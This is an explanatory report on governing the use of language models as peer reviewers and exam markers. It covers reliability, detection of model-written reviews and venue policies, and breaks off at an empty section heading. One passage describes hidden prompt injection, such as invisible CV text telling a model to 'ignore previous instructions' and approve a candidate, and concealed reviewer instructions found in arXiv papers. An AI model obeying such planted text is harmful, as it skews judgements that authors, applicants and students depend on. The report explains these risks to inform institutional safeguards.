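# Governing the use of language models as reviewers and graders in institutions

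## How institutions judge work, and where a language model enters

Academic conferences, journals, research funders, exam boards and universities rely on people to judge other people's work. For example, a reviewer might advise a conference to accept a paper, or an examiner might give an essay 14 marks out of 20. Careers and university places depend on these judgments. Many reviewers and examiners now use large language models (LLMs), programs such as ChatGPT that learn from very large collections of text to answer almost any request. Some institutions forbid this, some allow certain uses, and a few have started running their own models.

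A *model judge* is any language model that scores, ranks or criticises a person's work, or drafts such a judgement for a human to adopt. Rules for model judges must specify who may use one and who is responsible for its mistakes. Both depend on where the model enters the process, so it helps to know first how humans ordinarily judge work.

### A paper's path at a conference

The main computer science conferences review full papers, and acceptance counts as publication, as it does with journals in most other fields. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest, and *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how its latest edition worked.

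Authors submitted their papers in late January and received a decision by the end of April. The organisers matched each paper with several reviewers, who read it, wrote a report, scored it from 1 to 6 and recommended a decision. The programme chairs, who run the selection, recruited some reviewers in advance, and area chairs invited others for particular papers. Still others were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review other people's papers to have their own considered.

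The area chair is a senior academic who oversees a paper's reviewers, monitors the quality of their reports, leads the discussion, and writes a summary with a recommendation. Senior area chairs discuss borderline papers and try to keep standards consistent. The programme chairs make the final decision. ICML had four programme chairs in 2026 for almost 24,000 main-track papers, so in most cases they can have done little more than confirm the area chair's conclusion. The conference accepted 26.6% of all submissions.

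Authors can often respond to their reviewers before the decision. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs a very large conference, and its 2026 timetable gave authors in the second round of review about a week to respond. The reviewers then discussed the paper and could change their scores before the area chair made a recommendation.

### An exam script's path

Most pupils in England sit exams called GCSEs at about 16, and many go on to A levels at about 18. Exam boards set and mark both, and Ofqual, the qualifications regulator, oversees the boards.

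Subject specialists, most of them current or retired teachers, write the questions and the mark scheme, which sets out what earns a mark. JCQ's *Assessment and grade setting*, a guide from the boards' joint council, describes this stage. After the exam, a board typically splits each script by question. One examiner then marks many students' answers to the same question without knowing who wrote them, as *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025) explains to teachers.

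The examiner decides the mark but must follow a standard set by a principal examiner. According to Tes, an education magazine, markers must match that standard on practice scripts before they mark live ones. Most boards that mark on screen also mix in "seeds", answers whose marks senior examiners have already agreed. An examiner who strays far from the agreed mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may review that person's earlier marking, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Teachers often mark coursework themselves. The board then checks a sample from each school, a process called moderation, and adjusts the marks if the teachers were too harsh or too generous.

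The exam board converts marks into grades only at the end. Senior examiners compare scripts near each possible grade boundary with scripts from the year before, look at data on the students who sat the paper, and recommend the minimum mark for each grade. The board's responsible officer or chief executive endorses the outcome.

A school that suspects an error can ask for a review on the student's behalf. An independent reviewer then looks for mistakes in the original marking, and the mark can go down as well as up. Ofqual's *Review of marking for GCSE, AS and A Level results* (2026) lists two further steps: a formal appeal to the exam board, then an application to Ofqual. Ofqual checks whether the board followed its own procedures but does not re-mark the work.

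A human examiner is usually a sole marker, one whose mark stands without another judgement. In double marking, two markers judge the same work independently and someone compares their marks, but exam boards do not consider this feasible for every script in the few weeks they have. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026, notes that a second marker is unlikely to check a mark unless quality control or a later challenge picks it out. The examiner does have a detailed mark scheme, whereas the several reviewers of a conference paper have none.

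### The pressure to use models

ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. Over the same years, submissions to CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, rose from 3,182 to 6,730. Submissions to AAAI doubled in a single year, from about 15,000 to more than 30,000. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times as large as the previous one.

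Every paper needs several reviews. Reviewers for the main track at ICML 2026 wrote 90,822, or 3.8 per paper and a little over five per reviewer. They are mostly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors, and almost none of them are paid for reviewing (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). For exam boards, the difficulty is the deadline. Examiners at one English board mark more than seven million scripts in around 12 weeks each summer, according to AQA's *How exams work*. By comparison, AAAI's language model system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar a paper.

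### How a model produces a review or a mark

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. It adds that token to the sequence and predicts again. To get a review or a mark, a program joins a prompt stating the request ("review this paper for a conference"), a rubric or mark scheme with the criteria, and the document into one input. The model's continuation of that input is the review or the mark. The model does not first have to be trained on marked examples, and Williamson observes that supplying a mark scheme in this way does not make the scheme part of the model. The same answer may also get a different mark on a second run.

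Serious systems add steps to this basic process. The AAAI program converted each PDF into plain text and passed both versions through five stages, which checked in turn for problems in the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage received the prompts and results of the earlier ones. The model could run code to test a calculation and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft against the paper and revised it.

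*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) explains that a model processes every token through one mechanism, with no built-in distinction between instructions and the material they apply to. The institution's text and the author's therefore go through the same process. In older software, when a website passes a visitor's entry to a database, the programmer can fix in advance which part is the command and which part is data, and the database will never run the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have an equally complete fix. In his example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant has added invisible text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

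That line is a hidden instruction, which is text in a document that a human reader does not see but that a model receives and may act on. Security researchers class it as a form of prompt injection, the general name for smuggling instructions into a model's input. An audit in July 2025 found 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with concealed requests to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic type, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested a hidden instruction on 12 models and found that it could raise low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings in a substantial fraction of cases, though results differed greatly between models.

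Developers can make this harder by training a model to prioritize the user's request or by tagging the document as data, which is roughly what the LLMON method does. These measures lower the chance that the model follows the wrong text, but they do not fully separate instructions from data. David C advises keeping models out of uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Five positions a model can hold

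The same model, with the same weaknesses, can do very different amounts of harm depending on the position an institution gives it.

| Position | What the model does | Who sees its output | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private aid | Helps a human judge understand the work or word the judgement | That judge alone | That judge |
| Labelled extra opinion | Writes a separate review that carries a label saying a model wrote it | Authors, reviewers and chairs | The chairs, who decide |
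| Second marker | Gives a mark that counts alongside a human's | The exam board | Another human marker, if the two marks differ by more than a set amount |
| Checker of human marks | Gives a mark that does not count but can raise an alarm | The exam board's quality staff | The human who reviews the flagged answer |
| Sole judge | Gives the mark that stands | The person judged, as a result | Nobody before release; afterwards a reviewer, if someone challenges the mark |

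In 2026, ICML allowed some of its reviewers the first position and held them responsible for every word of their reviews. This arrangement is the hardest to supervise, although it looks modest because the reviewer can discard the model's output. The area chair receives a review submitted by a person and cannot tell what a model contributed. AAAI chose the second position for its 2026 conference, where each paper received one labelled AI review without a score. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) leaves all decisions to humans.

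The same software could serve as a second marker or a checker, but small errors have different effects in the two roles. Suppose a board averages a human mark with a model mark and calls in another examiner only when the two differ by more than three marks. A model that marks a certain kind of answer three marks too low then lowers the student's result by a mark and a half without triggering a review. If the model is only a checker, the human mark stands and the student loses nothing. A checker can still do harm more slowly. Williamson mentions that a board could use discrepancies to decide which examiners to retrain, and a checker with a consistent fault would lead the board to choose the wrong ones.

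Williamson sees an advantage in having the model and the examiner mark in parallel, because an examiner who has already seen a mark tends to give one closer to it. If a model instead marks everything and a person approves each mark, no labour is saved when the person checks properly. A person who doesn't check properly is probably showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and the model is then in effect the sole marker. England does not allow an AI system to be the sole marker for regulated qualifications, so the quality of the human check matters a good deal there.

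### Reliable marks and valid marks

Reliability is how far repeated judgements of the same work agree, and validity is how far a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, illustrate the difference with a ten-word spelling test. Different markers would all give the same score, but they would learn very little from it about how well a child writes. In a more extreme example, a model that measures only essay length would produce marks that are highly reproducible but close to meaningless.

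In an invented example, such a model marks two essays, one short and one long, that both deserve 12 out of 20.

| | Short essay | Long essay |
|---|---|---|
| Three human examiners | 10, 12, 14 | 11, 14, 11 |
| Model judge, three runs | 10, 10, 10 | 14, 14, 14 |

The examiners disagree, but their marks average 12 for both essays. Their mistakes are random errors, which fall on either side of the right mark and tend to cancel out. The model gives consistent marks, but they are wrong every time. Its mistake is a systematic error, which recurs in the same direction whenever a certain feature, here length, is present.

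A mark can be written as *X = T + b + e*, where *T* is the mark the work deserves, *b* is the systematic error and *e* is the random error. If *n* markers err independently, averaging their marks divides the typical size of *e* by √*n*, so using four markers halves it. Averaging more runs of the same model does not change *b*.

The usual reliability statistic will not reveal the problem. Williamson gives its textbook definition as the variance of true scores divided by the variance of the marks given. In that theory, a "true score" is the average mark a piece of work would get if the same procedure were run repeatedly, so it includes any steady bonus for length. With each row's averages as its true scores, the formula gives a perfect 1 for the model and 0 for the examiners, although only the examiners were right on average.

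Human examiners also make systematic errors, but these differ from person to person, so when a board employs thousands of examiners, different errors affect different candidates. One model marking every script applies the same error to everyone. The public may mind this more than inconsistency. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Newton's argument that people tolerate random error in exams better than bias, because qualifications exist to replace nepotism and bribery as ways of allocating opportunities, and a random mistake at least favours nobody.

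In Verma's own experiment, six OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5, reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics, three times each at several settings. Four models accepted nearly every paper and the other two accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. If a model overrates every paper by the same amount, organisers can correct for it by raising the acceptance threshold. An error tied to length or style is harder to correct, because it moves some papers above others of equal quality, and organisers have to discover which feature is responsible before they can adjust for it.

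## How common model-assisted review and grading are

Few reviewers disclose using a language model, so researchers estimate how many use one. They have counted words typical of AI-generated text across whole conferences' reviews, run AI-text detectors on individual reviews, and asked reviewers directly. Recent estimates range from 2% to more than 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each method counts.

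### Counting marker words

Language models favour certain words. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, studied reviews for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. In the conference's first round of reviewing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a sentence was about 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and about ten times as likely to contain "commendable".

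Suppose a word of this kind appears in 1% of reviews written by people, 10% of reviews written by a model, and 2.5% of the reviews a conference has just received. If *α* is the share that a model wrote, the observed frequency is a weighted average of the other two:

2.5 = (1 − *α*) × 1 + *α* × 10

Solving for *α* gives (2.5 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 17%. The calculation does not identify any particular review as model-written.

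One word would be fragile evidence, so Liang and colleagues used every adjective except technical terms. They took the human frequencies from reviews for the 2018 to 2022 conferences, all written before ChatGPT. For the model frequencies, they gave a model the conference's own instructions and had it review papers. They could then work out, for each sentence *x*, how probable its adjectives were if a person wrote it, *P(x)*, and if a model did, *Q(x)*. Their estimate is the value of *α* that maximises this sum over all the sentences:

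Σ log[(1 − *α*)*P(x)* + *α* *Q(x)*]

The estimate is the mixture of human and model writing that best explains the adjectives in the reviews. In tests on mixtures with known shares of model writing, from 0 to 25%, the estimate was off by at most 2.4 percentage points.

The result is the share of text that a model wrote or heavily rewrote. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate hardly changed. When they had a model expand a skeleton of bullet points into a full review, the method counted nearly all of the text as model-written. The method therefore can't distinguish a reviewer who reaches every judgement alone and has ChatGPT write up the notes from one who has ChatGPT produce the whole review without opening the paper.

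Over time, the estimate can become too high or too low. If reviewers pick up the marker word from reading model prose and start using it in 1.5% of the reviews they write themselves, the true share in the example is about 12%, but the old human frequency still gives an estimate of 17%. If instead a newer model uses the word in only 5% of its reviews, the true share is 37.5%, and the old figures again give 17%. Researchers can correct for a newer model by sampling its reviews. Correcting for a change in human writing is harder, because they can no longer be sure that people wrote a new batch of reviews.

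### Running a detector on each review

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, usually after training on examples of human and model writing. It labels each review separately, so researchers can count reviews instead of sentences. The count is too high if the detector flags human work and too low if it misses model-written reviews, for instance because a person edited them or they came from a model it was not trained on.

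Reviews written before ChatGPT are a good test of how often a detector mistakes human writing for a model's, since nearly all of them must be human work. They cannot test how well a detector distinguishes human drafts polished by a model from reviews written entirely by one, because they include hardly any examples of either. A detector could make no errors on these reviews and still label too many polished drafts "fully generated".

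The labels are also easy to misread. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used a detector made by the company Pangram on papers submitted in 2026. The detector splits a paper into stretches of text and reports the percentage of stretches it flags. A score of 100% means that every stretch appears to contain some AI-generated text, and the organisers warned that it does not mean a model wrote every word.

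### Asking reviewers

Surveys can pick up use that leaves no trace in a review, such as asking a model to explain a difficult proof. They are also the only one of the three methods that can show what reviewers used a model for. But reviewers who broke a rule have a reason to deny it, which lowers the reported rate. People with strong views on AI may be more likely to respond, which could push the rate either way. The rate also depends a lot on whether the question counts a grammar check as using AI.

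### Why the figures differ so much

In an invented example, 100 reviewers each write one review, all of the same length.

| Reviewers | What they use a model for | Model-written share of each review |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Nothing | None |
| 30 | To explain the paper, before writing the review themselves | None |
| 20 | To rewrite half of their sentences | Half |
| 10 | To write the whole review | All |

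A survey answered honestly would find that 60% of these reviewers used a model. A perfect detector would find model-written text in 30% of the reviews and label 10% fully generated. The word-frequency method would estimate that a model wrote 20% of the text. All four figures would be correct, but a journalist who reported the 10% figure one year and the 60% figure the next could describe a sixfold rise even though nobody's behaviour had changed.

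IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, surveyed 348 physical scientists, and 32% said they had used generative AI in peer review in some form. Feetham-Walker (2025), in *How is AI used in peer review?*, calls this significantly higher than earlier estimates, including the 7–17% from Liang and colleagues. This comparison is mistaken because 32% is the share of people who reported any use, while 7–17% is the share of text that a model substantially wrote. Both figures could be true of the same reviewers at the same time. Only 2% of the survey's respondents said they had used AI to create a review for them.

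### What the review texts show

The earliest large estimates come from reviews written in 2023. Liang and colleagues put the model-written share of the text at 10.6% for ICLR, 9.1% for NeurIPS, 6.5% for the robotics conference CoRL and 16.9% for EMNLP. EMNLP is a conference on language processing, and its reviewers probably knew the new tools best. These figures are slightly high, because the method gave between 1.6% and 2.4% for reviews written before ChatGPT existed at the three conferences with earlier reviews. The researchers found no significant rise at 15 journals in the *Nature* group.

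Model-assisted review was still much less common at medical journals than at machine learning conferences in 2024. The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector on nearly 30,000 reviewer comments at ten of its journals. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that it flagged 4.8% of the comments from 2024, compared with 4 of the 12,908 from before ChatGPT. The detector could not distinguish comments written entirely by a model from those a model had translated or edited. The number of flagged comments fell briefly after the journals banned reviewers from using generative AI, then rose again.

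Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, give the clearest picture of growth because they applied the same approach to every year. They trained detectors on reviews from 2021 and ran them on later samples. They flagged 0.1% of ICLR reviews for the 2022 conference, none for 2023, 7.3% for 2024 and 20% for 2025. At *Nature Communications*, the flagged share rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, so at least one journal in the *Nature* group has started to follow the conferences. The journal's 2025 figure comes from 50 flagged reviews out of 406, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 16%.

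Shen and Wang think their figures mostly capture AI-written reviews that people barely edited, and that the figures understate AI assistance overall. Their detectors may also miss reviews from other models, because all the AI reviews used for training came from one model, DeepSeek Reasoner, answering one prompt.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the word-frequency method to single reviews and counted those with an estimated model-written share above 15%. They found that 26.7% of ICLR 2025 reviews passed this threshold, almost twice the previous year's share. This count should be higher than a count of fully generated reviews, since it can include reviews that a model only partly rewrote. Some of the individual classifications are bound to be wrong, because a single review contains far fewer adjectives than a whole conference's reviews.

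The most widely reported figure concerns ICLR 2026. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University had received reviews that seemed oddly wordy and asked for unusual statistics, so he offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference for AI-generated text, and the company Pangram did. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that over half showed some AI involvement, from light editing upwards. There were about 75,800 reviews in total, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which quotes *Nature*.

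Pangram sells the detector, and Emi ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, so the company gains if the problem looks large. But it did run a control on ICLR reviews from 2022, in which the detector labelled no human review as fully AI-generated and about one in 10,000 as heavily edited. At that rate, the detector would wrongly label about eight human reviews as heavily edited in all of ICLR 2026, so mistakes with purely human reviews cannot account for nearly 16,000 cases. The boundary between heavy editing and full generation is doubtful, since the control could not test it. The claim that many reviews had some AI involvement therefore seems well supported, but the split between the 21% labelled fully generated and the rest depends on the company's own classification.

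ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so several groups have studied it, and their results depend heavily on the unit they count. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) cites an earlier study's estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for the 2024 conference involved AI assistance.

| ICLR edition | What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
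|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Text that a model substantially wrote | 10.6% | Liang and colleagues |
| 2024 | Reviews with AI assistance | At least 15.8% | Earlier study cited by Văduva and colleagues |
| 2024 | Reviews that look AI-generated | 7.3% | Shen and Wang |
| 2025 | Reviews estimated to be more than 15% model-written | 26.7% | Sharma and colleagues |
| 2025 | Reviews that look AI-generated | 20.0% | Shen and Wang |
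| 2026 | Fully AI-generated reviews | 21% | Emi |
| 2026 | Reviews with any AI involvement | Over half | Emi |

The 20% for 2025 and the 21% for 2026 come from detectors that define "AI-generated" differently, so they don't show whether growth has stopped. Two methods can disagree widely even on identical texts. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) compares word frequencies with Pangram on computer science survey articles, which summarise a field's literature and are not peer reviews. By word frequencies, the estimated AI-generated share slightly more than doubled, from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025. By Pangram, it rose almost sixfold, from 7.4% to 43.3%. Part of the gap between the methods again comes from their units, since one measures a share of content and the other a share of articles.

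These figures do not cover reviews that organisers openly commission from a model, which are still rare. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) checked 111 leading AI conferences and medical journals in May 2026 for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* and found two that commission such reviews: AAAI, which labels them, and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. Most model use in reviewing is therefore by reviewers on their own initiative.

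Liang and colleagues found more model-written text in peer reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, and in reviews whose writers reported low confidence or later took little part in discussion with the authors. These are correlations. Having too many papers to review might lead someone both to use a model and to skip the discussion.

### What reviewers report

The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported that 53% of reviewers use AI tools (*Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace*, 2025). In the same announcement, Frontiers argues for more use of AI in reviewing, so it is not neutral.

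According to a summary by the standards organisation NISO, *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), 77% of researchers in China had used AI for peer review, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. Early-career researchers were more likely to have used it than senior ones (61% compared with 45%). The survey's overall figure of 53% will not describe a journal's reviewers if they come from a different mix of countries than the survey's respondents.

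Reviewers most often used AI to write the report (59%), followed by summarising the paper (29%). The 59% must be a share of those who use AI, or roughly 31% of all reviewers, since only 53% of reviewers use it at all. "Writing the report" could mean anything from fixing sentences to generating the whole text. In the IOP survey, the most common use was improving grammar and flow, and 13% of all respondents used AI to digest or summarise a paper. IOP does not allow reviewers to write reports with generative AI, so some may have been reluctant to tell the publisher they had, and the 2% who admitted having AI create a review is best read as a minimum.

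The most detailed self-reports come from ICML 2026. Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey in July 2026, after reviewing ended. In it, 662 of 1,311 reviewers (50.5%) said they had used a language model at some point in the process, as did 46.9% of 160 area chairs.

These figures depend heavily on the conference's rules. ICML had assigned 37% of its reviewers to a policy that allowed limited model use and 63% to one that prohibited it. In the first group, 91.5% reported using a model, as did 22.5% of the second group despite the ban. Weighting these rates by group size gives about 48%, close to the survey's overall result. Without the ban, the figure would probably have been much higher. Among non-users who gave a reason, 61.7% cited the rules.

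Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, which excluded the 1–2% whom organisers had caught using a model against the rules. It also overrepresented reviewers who had received the top reviewing award, who made up 41% of those who answered the question about awards but 25% of all reviewers. Reweighting for this barely changed the share who admitted breaking the rules, but it could not correct for other differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't.

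Among reviewers who used a model, 73.8% had it edit or polish text they had written, 66.5% used it to understand the paper, and 37.5% used it to look into related work. Of all reviewers surveyed, including non-users, about 37% polished text with a model and about a third used one to understand a paper.

Of the reviewers under the looser policy, 40.7% had a model check technical correctness, 22.8% had it expand notes into full text, 16.2% had it draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had it identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The rules prohibited the last two uses, which also matter most for the question of who is judging the paper, because the model supplies some of the criticism. A review expanded from the reviewer's own notes would look much the same under the word-frequency method as one a model drafted.

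Area chairs used models differently from reviewers. Of the 72 area chairs who described their use, 47.2% mentioned polishing their writing, 45.8% mentioned combining the views of several reviewers, and only 16.7% mentioned understanding the paper. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for reviewers, because Kim and colleagues gave reviewers a list of tasks to tick but asked area chairs to answer in their own words, and open-ended questions tend to produce lower percentages. A model's summary of the reviews may influence the chair's recommendation without any reviewer or author seeing the summary.

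Kim and colleagues also ran the detector Pangram on a sample of reviews from the same conference. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers allowed to use a model said they had, but Pangram found signs of AI in only 63% to 71% of their reviews, depending on which policy they had originally preferred. Much of the difference probably comes from use that leaves no trace in the text. Among reviewers banned from using a model, only 22.5% admitted using one, while Pangram flagged between 41% and 53% of reviews. Some reviewers may have hidden their use even though the survey was anonymous. Others may have used a grammar checker with a model built in, which was tolerated under the ban, and some of the flags may be false positives. As measures of any model use at all, detectors can therefore give too low a figure where models are allowed, and surveys can do so where they are banned.

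### Grant review and marking

All of these figures concern papers, and they cannot be assumed to apply to funding panels or exam boards, where the rules and the work are different. Grant reviews are also harder to study from outside because funders usually keep them confidential, so an independent researcher cannot download them and run a detector, as several have done with ICLR reviews. Evanko and Di Natale took their reviewer comments from the cancer journals' own submission system, and a funder could likewise run a detector on its own reviews, using those from before 2022 as a control.

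Marking leaves less evidence of model use. If a teacher asks a model for a mark and copies down the number, a detector has no text to examine. Written feedback can be tested, but the result may mislead. A detector would flag a teacher who decides every mark alone and uses a model only to word the comments, but it would miss one who takes the mark from a model and writes the comments by hand.

An exam board that marks on screen can count official model use from its own records, but a survey is often the only way to learn whether teachers use models when marking essays at home. The survey would need to ask separately about using a model to word feedback, to suggest a mark and to set the final mark. A single question about "using AI for marking" would group teachers who tidied up a comment with those who let a model grade the class.

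## What journals, conferences and funders allow reviewers to do

Each venue sets its own policy on reviewers' use of language models, so a use that one venue allows may break the rules at another. Fichtl and colleagues read the reviewer policies of 63 highly ranked AI conferences and 48 high-impact medical journals in May 2026.

| Policy | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers may use AI for some purposes | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
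| Reviewers may not use AI | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| The venue itself runs AI-assisted reviewing | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

Conferences that allow some use of AI mostly permit help with language. The medical journals' rules mainly protect confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 that allow some use forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript. Fichtl and colleagues link the difference to medicine's more developed publication ethics, particularly the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which most medical journals follow. In 2023 the ICMJE told reviewers to ask a journal's permission before using AI and warned that confidentiality might rule out uploading a manuscript.

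The journal figures also count some publishers' decisions several times. Seven *Lancet* titles and five *JAMA* titles account for 12 of the 28 bans, so journals with bans could go from a majority to a minority if two publishers changed their policies. Some entries may already be out of date. The survey lists *Medical Image Analysis*, an Elsevier journal, as banning AI, but *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026) describes an updated Elsevier policy that lets reviewers use it for certain tasks.

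Careful readers can classify the same venue differently. Fichtl and colleagues report that ECCV, a computer vision conference, lets reviewers polish their text with AI, while Kim and colleagues list its 2026 edition as banning AI completely. ICML counts as allowing partial use, although most of its reviewers in 2026 worked under a ban. The percentages are therefore a rough guide, and the exact provisions matter more.

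### Keeping the paper confidential

Authors submit unpublished work expecting that only the people handling it will see it. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a commercial chatbot gives the company that runs the chatbot a copy, which it may store or use to train later models. ACM, the computing society that sponsors CHI, forbids reviewers from uploading submissions to any outside system that does not promise to keep them confidential.

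The *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* from ISCA, a computer architecture conference, bar reviewers from using language models at all. One reason is that giving a model a draft review can reveal what the paper contains, even if the reviewer never uploads the paper. The other is that reviewers are supposed to destroy their copies of the paper afterwards, which is hard to enforce once an AI company has a copy.

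ICML let some reviewers upload papers, but only to tools whose providers do not train on the data and limit how long they keep it. A university subscription would qualify, as would a personal account with training switched off or a model that the reviewer hosts. The organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), acknowledged in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that this definition was an oversimplification. They also said that they could not realistically enforce it and would have to trust reviewers, as they always had on confidentiality.

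Elsevier is stricter. According to Panda, reviewers may use only private tools and must not paste in any part of the manuscript. They can ask a model to polish their own comments if the comments contain nothing confidential. But a comment such as "the drug lowered blood pressure only in younger patients" discloses an unpublished result, so a reviewer who takes the rule literally can use a model to polish only fairly general remarks.

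PREreview is a platform for reviews of preprints, which are already public. Even so, *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) tells reviewers never to feed a whole preprint to a model and ask for a review, partly because the text could end up in training data without the author's consent. Confidentiality is therefore only one objection to uploading. Some authors also want a say in what AI companies do with their work, even after publication.

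### Which tasks a model may do

Kim and colleagues compared the rules of computing conferences and a few general science journals, and found that they range from complete bans to almost no restrictions on particular tasks. CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, bans reviewers from using language models. *Nature*, *PNAS* and ACM's conferences let reviewers use them to improve grammar and clarity. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, also allows tools that help check proofs. ICLR and COLM, a conference on language models, don't forbid any particular kind of help, but rely on reviewers to disclose their use of models and take responsibility for their reviews.

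ICML gave the most detailed list. Its conservative policy banned language models, except those built into search engines or spelling checkers. Its permissive policy separated allowed uses from banned ones as follows.

| Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions about the paper | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Asking about background concepts | Asking about its quality, strengths or weaknesses |
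| Finding related work and overlaps with it | Asking for questions to put to the authors |
| Polishing the final review | Asking for key points, an outline or a full review |

The conference also suggested that reviewers first read the paper with the model available to answer questions. They would then write a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgement and three main reasons for it, all without the model. After that, they could use the model to polish the wording.

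Agarwal and colleagues banned summaries because they wanted human assessment to remain a crucial part of reviewing. Their choice makes sense, because deciding what belongs in a summary involves judging what matters in the paper. However, a reviewer could still get much the same information by asking enough clarifying questions.

NeurIPS (2026) supplies the model itself. Its handbook for the main track allows reviewers to use only the conference's own model, and only on papers where the organisers specifically permit it. In the experiment behind this rule, NeurIPS assigns each participating reviewer's papers at random to one of three conditions: no model, a model with minimal guidance, or a model with more structured guidance. The system logs everything the reviewer types and the model returns, and replaces all identities with random strings. The NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations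 is not part of the experiment and bans models completely.

CHI 2027 is using models mostly to help the organisers, and no AI system decides whether to accept or reject a paper. Cox, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*, describe tools that check whether a submission is complete, match papers to reviewers and help chairs decide on desk rejections (rejections without a full review). They argue that people and software miss different things, and point out that the company GPTZero found references to apparently non-existent publications in NeurIPS and ICLR papers that human reviewers had passed. A narrow automated check can catch such references without assessing the paper's quality.

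### Authors' consent and ICML's two policies

In 2025 ICML banned all reviewers from using language models. Before the 2026 conference, Agarwal and colleagues ran two anonymous surveys of past reviewers. The first went to 1,100 people and offered a choice between two policies that both allowed some use. Of the 150 people who replied, several asked why a complete ban was not an option. The second survey included a ban and drew 74 replies from 500 people. As reviewers, about 40% of these respondents strongly preferred the ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use. As authors, about half would have required the ban for their own papers. The organisers concluded that any single policy would alienate a large part of the community, so they adopted both the ban and a policy of limited use.

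The real choices, which Kim and colleagues report, were less divided.

| Who chose | Wanted the ban | Wanted limited use | Accepted either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of 23,918 papers | 29.4% | Not an option | 70.6% |
| 16,824 reviewers | 16.2% | 33.9% | 49.9% |

Demand for a ban was much lower than the survey had suggested. With only 74 replies, the survey could easily have been wrong by ten percentage points, but a gap this large probably has other causes too. Perhaps many people who favour a ban in principle will accept the alternative when a form offers "either". The survey had already included a reminder that requiring a ban meant every author of the paper who was also a reviewer had to be willing to work without a model.

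Each reviewer followed one policy for all their papers. Papers whose authors required the ban went only to reviewers working under it, while other papers could go to reviewers under either policy. The published rules allowed the organisers to put reviewers who preferred limited use under the ban, but *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers never did this to anyone who strongly preferred limited use.

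Since 63% of all reviewers nevertheless worked under the ban, roughly nine in ten of those willing to accept either policy must have been assigned to it. This is probably because reviewers under the ban could take any paper, whereas reviewers who used a model could take only papers whose authors allowed it. Even when authors permitted limited use, many of their reviewers would therefore have been working under the ban.

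ICML also hid authors' choices from reviewers and area chairs, who therefore could not hold those choices against the authors. Authors could not see which policy their reviewers followed, so those who had consented to model use never learned whether it had happened.

NeurIPS asks both sides for consent, and only papers whose authors agree enter its experiment. Consent is a harder question when a conference runs a model on every paper, as AAAI did. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, a majority of respondents supported some trial of labelled AI reviews at ICML, with 22.2% favouring one for all submissions and 31.7% only for authors who opted in. Another 29.9% wanted no trial.

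### Declaring model use and answering for the result

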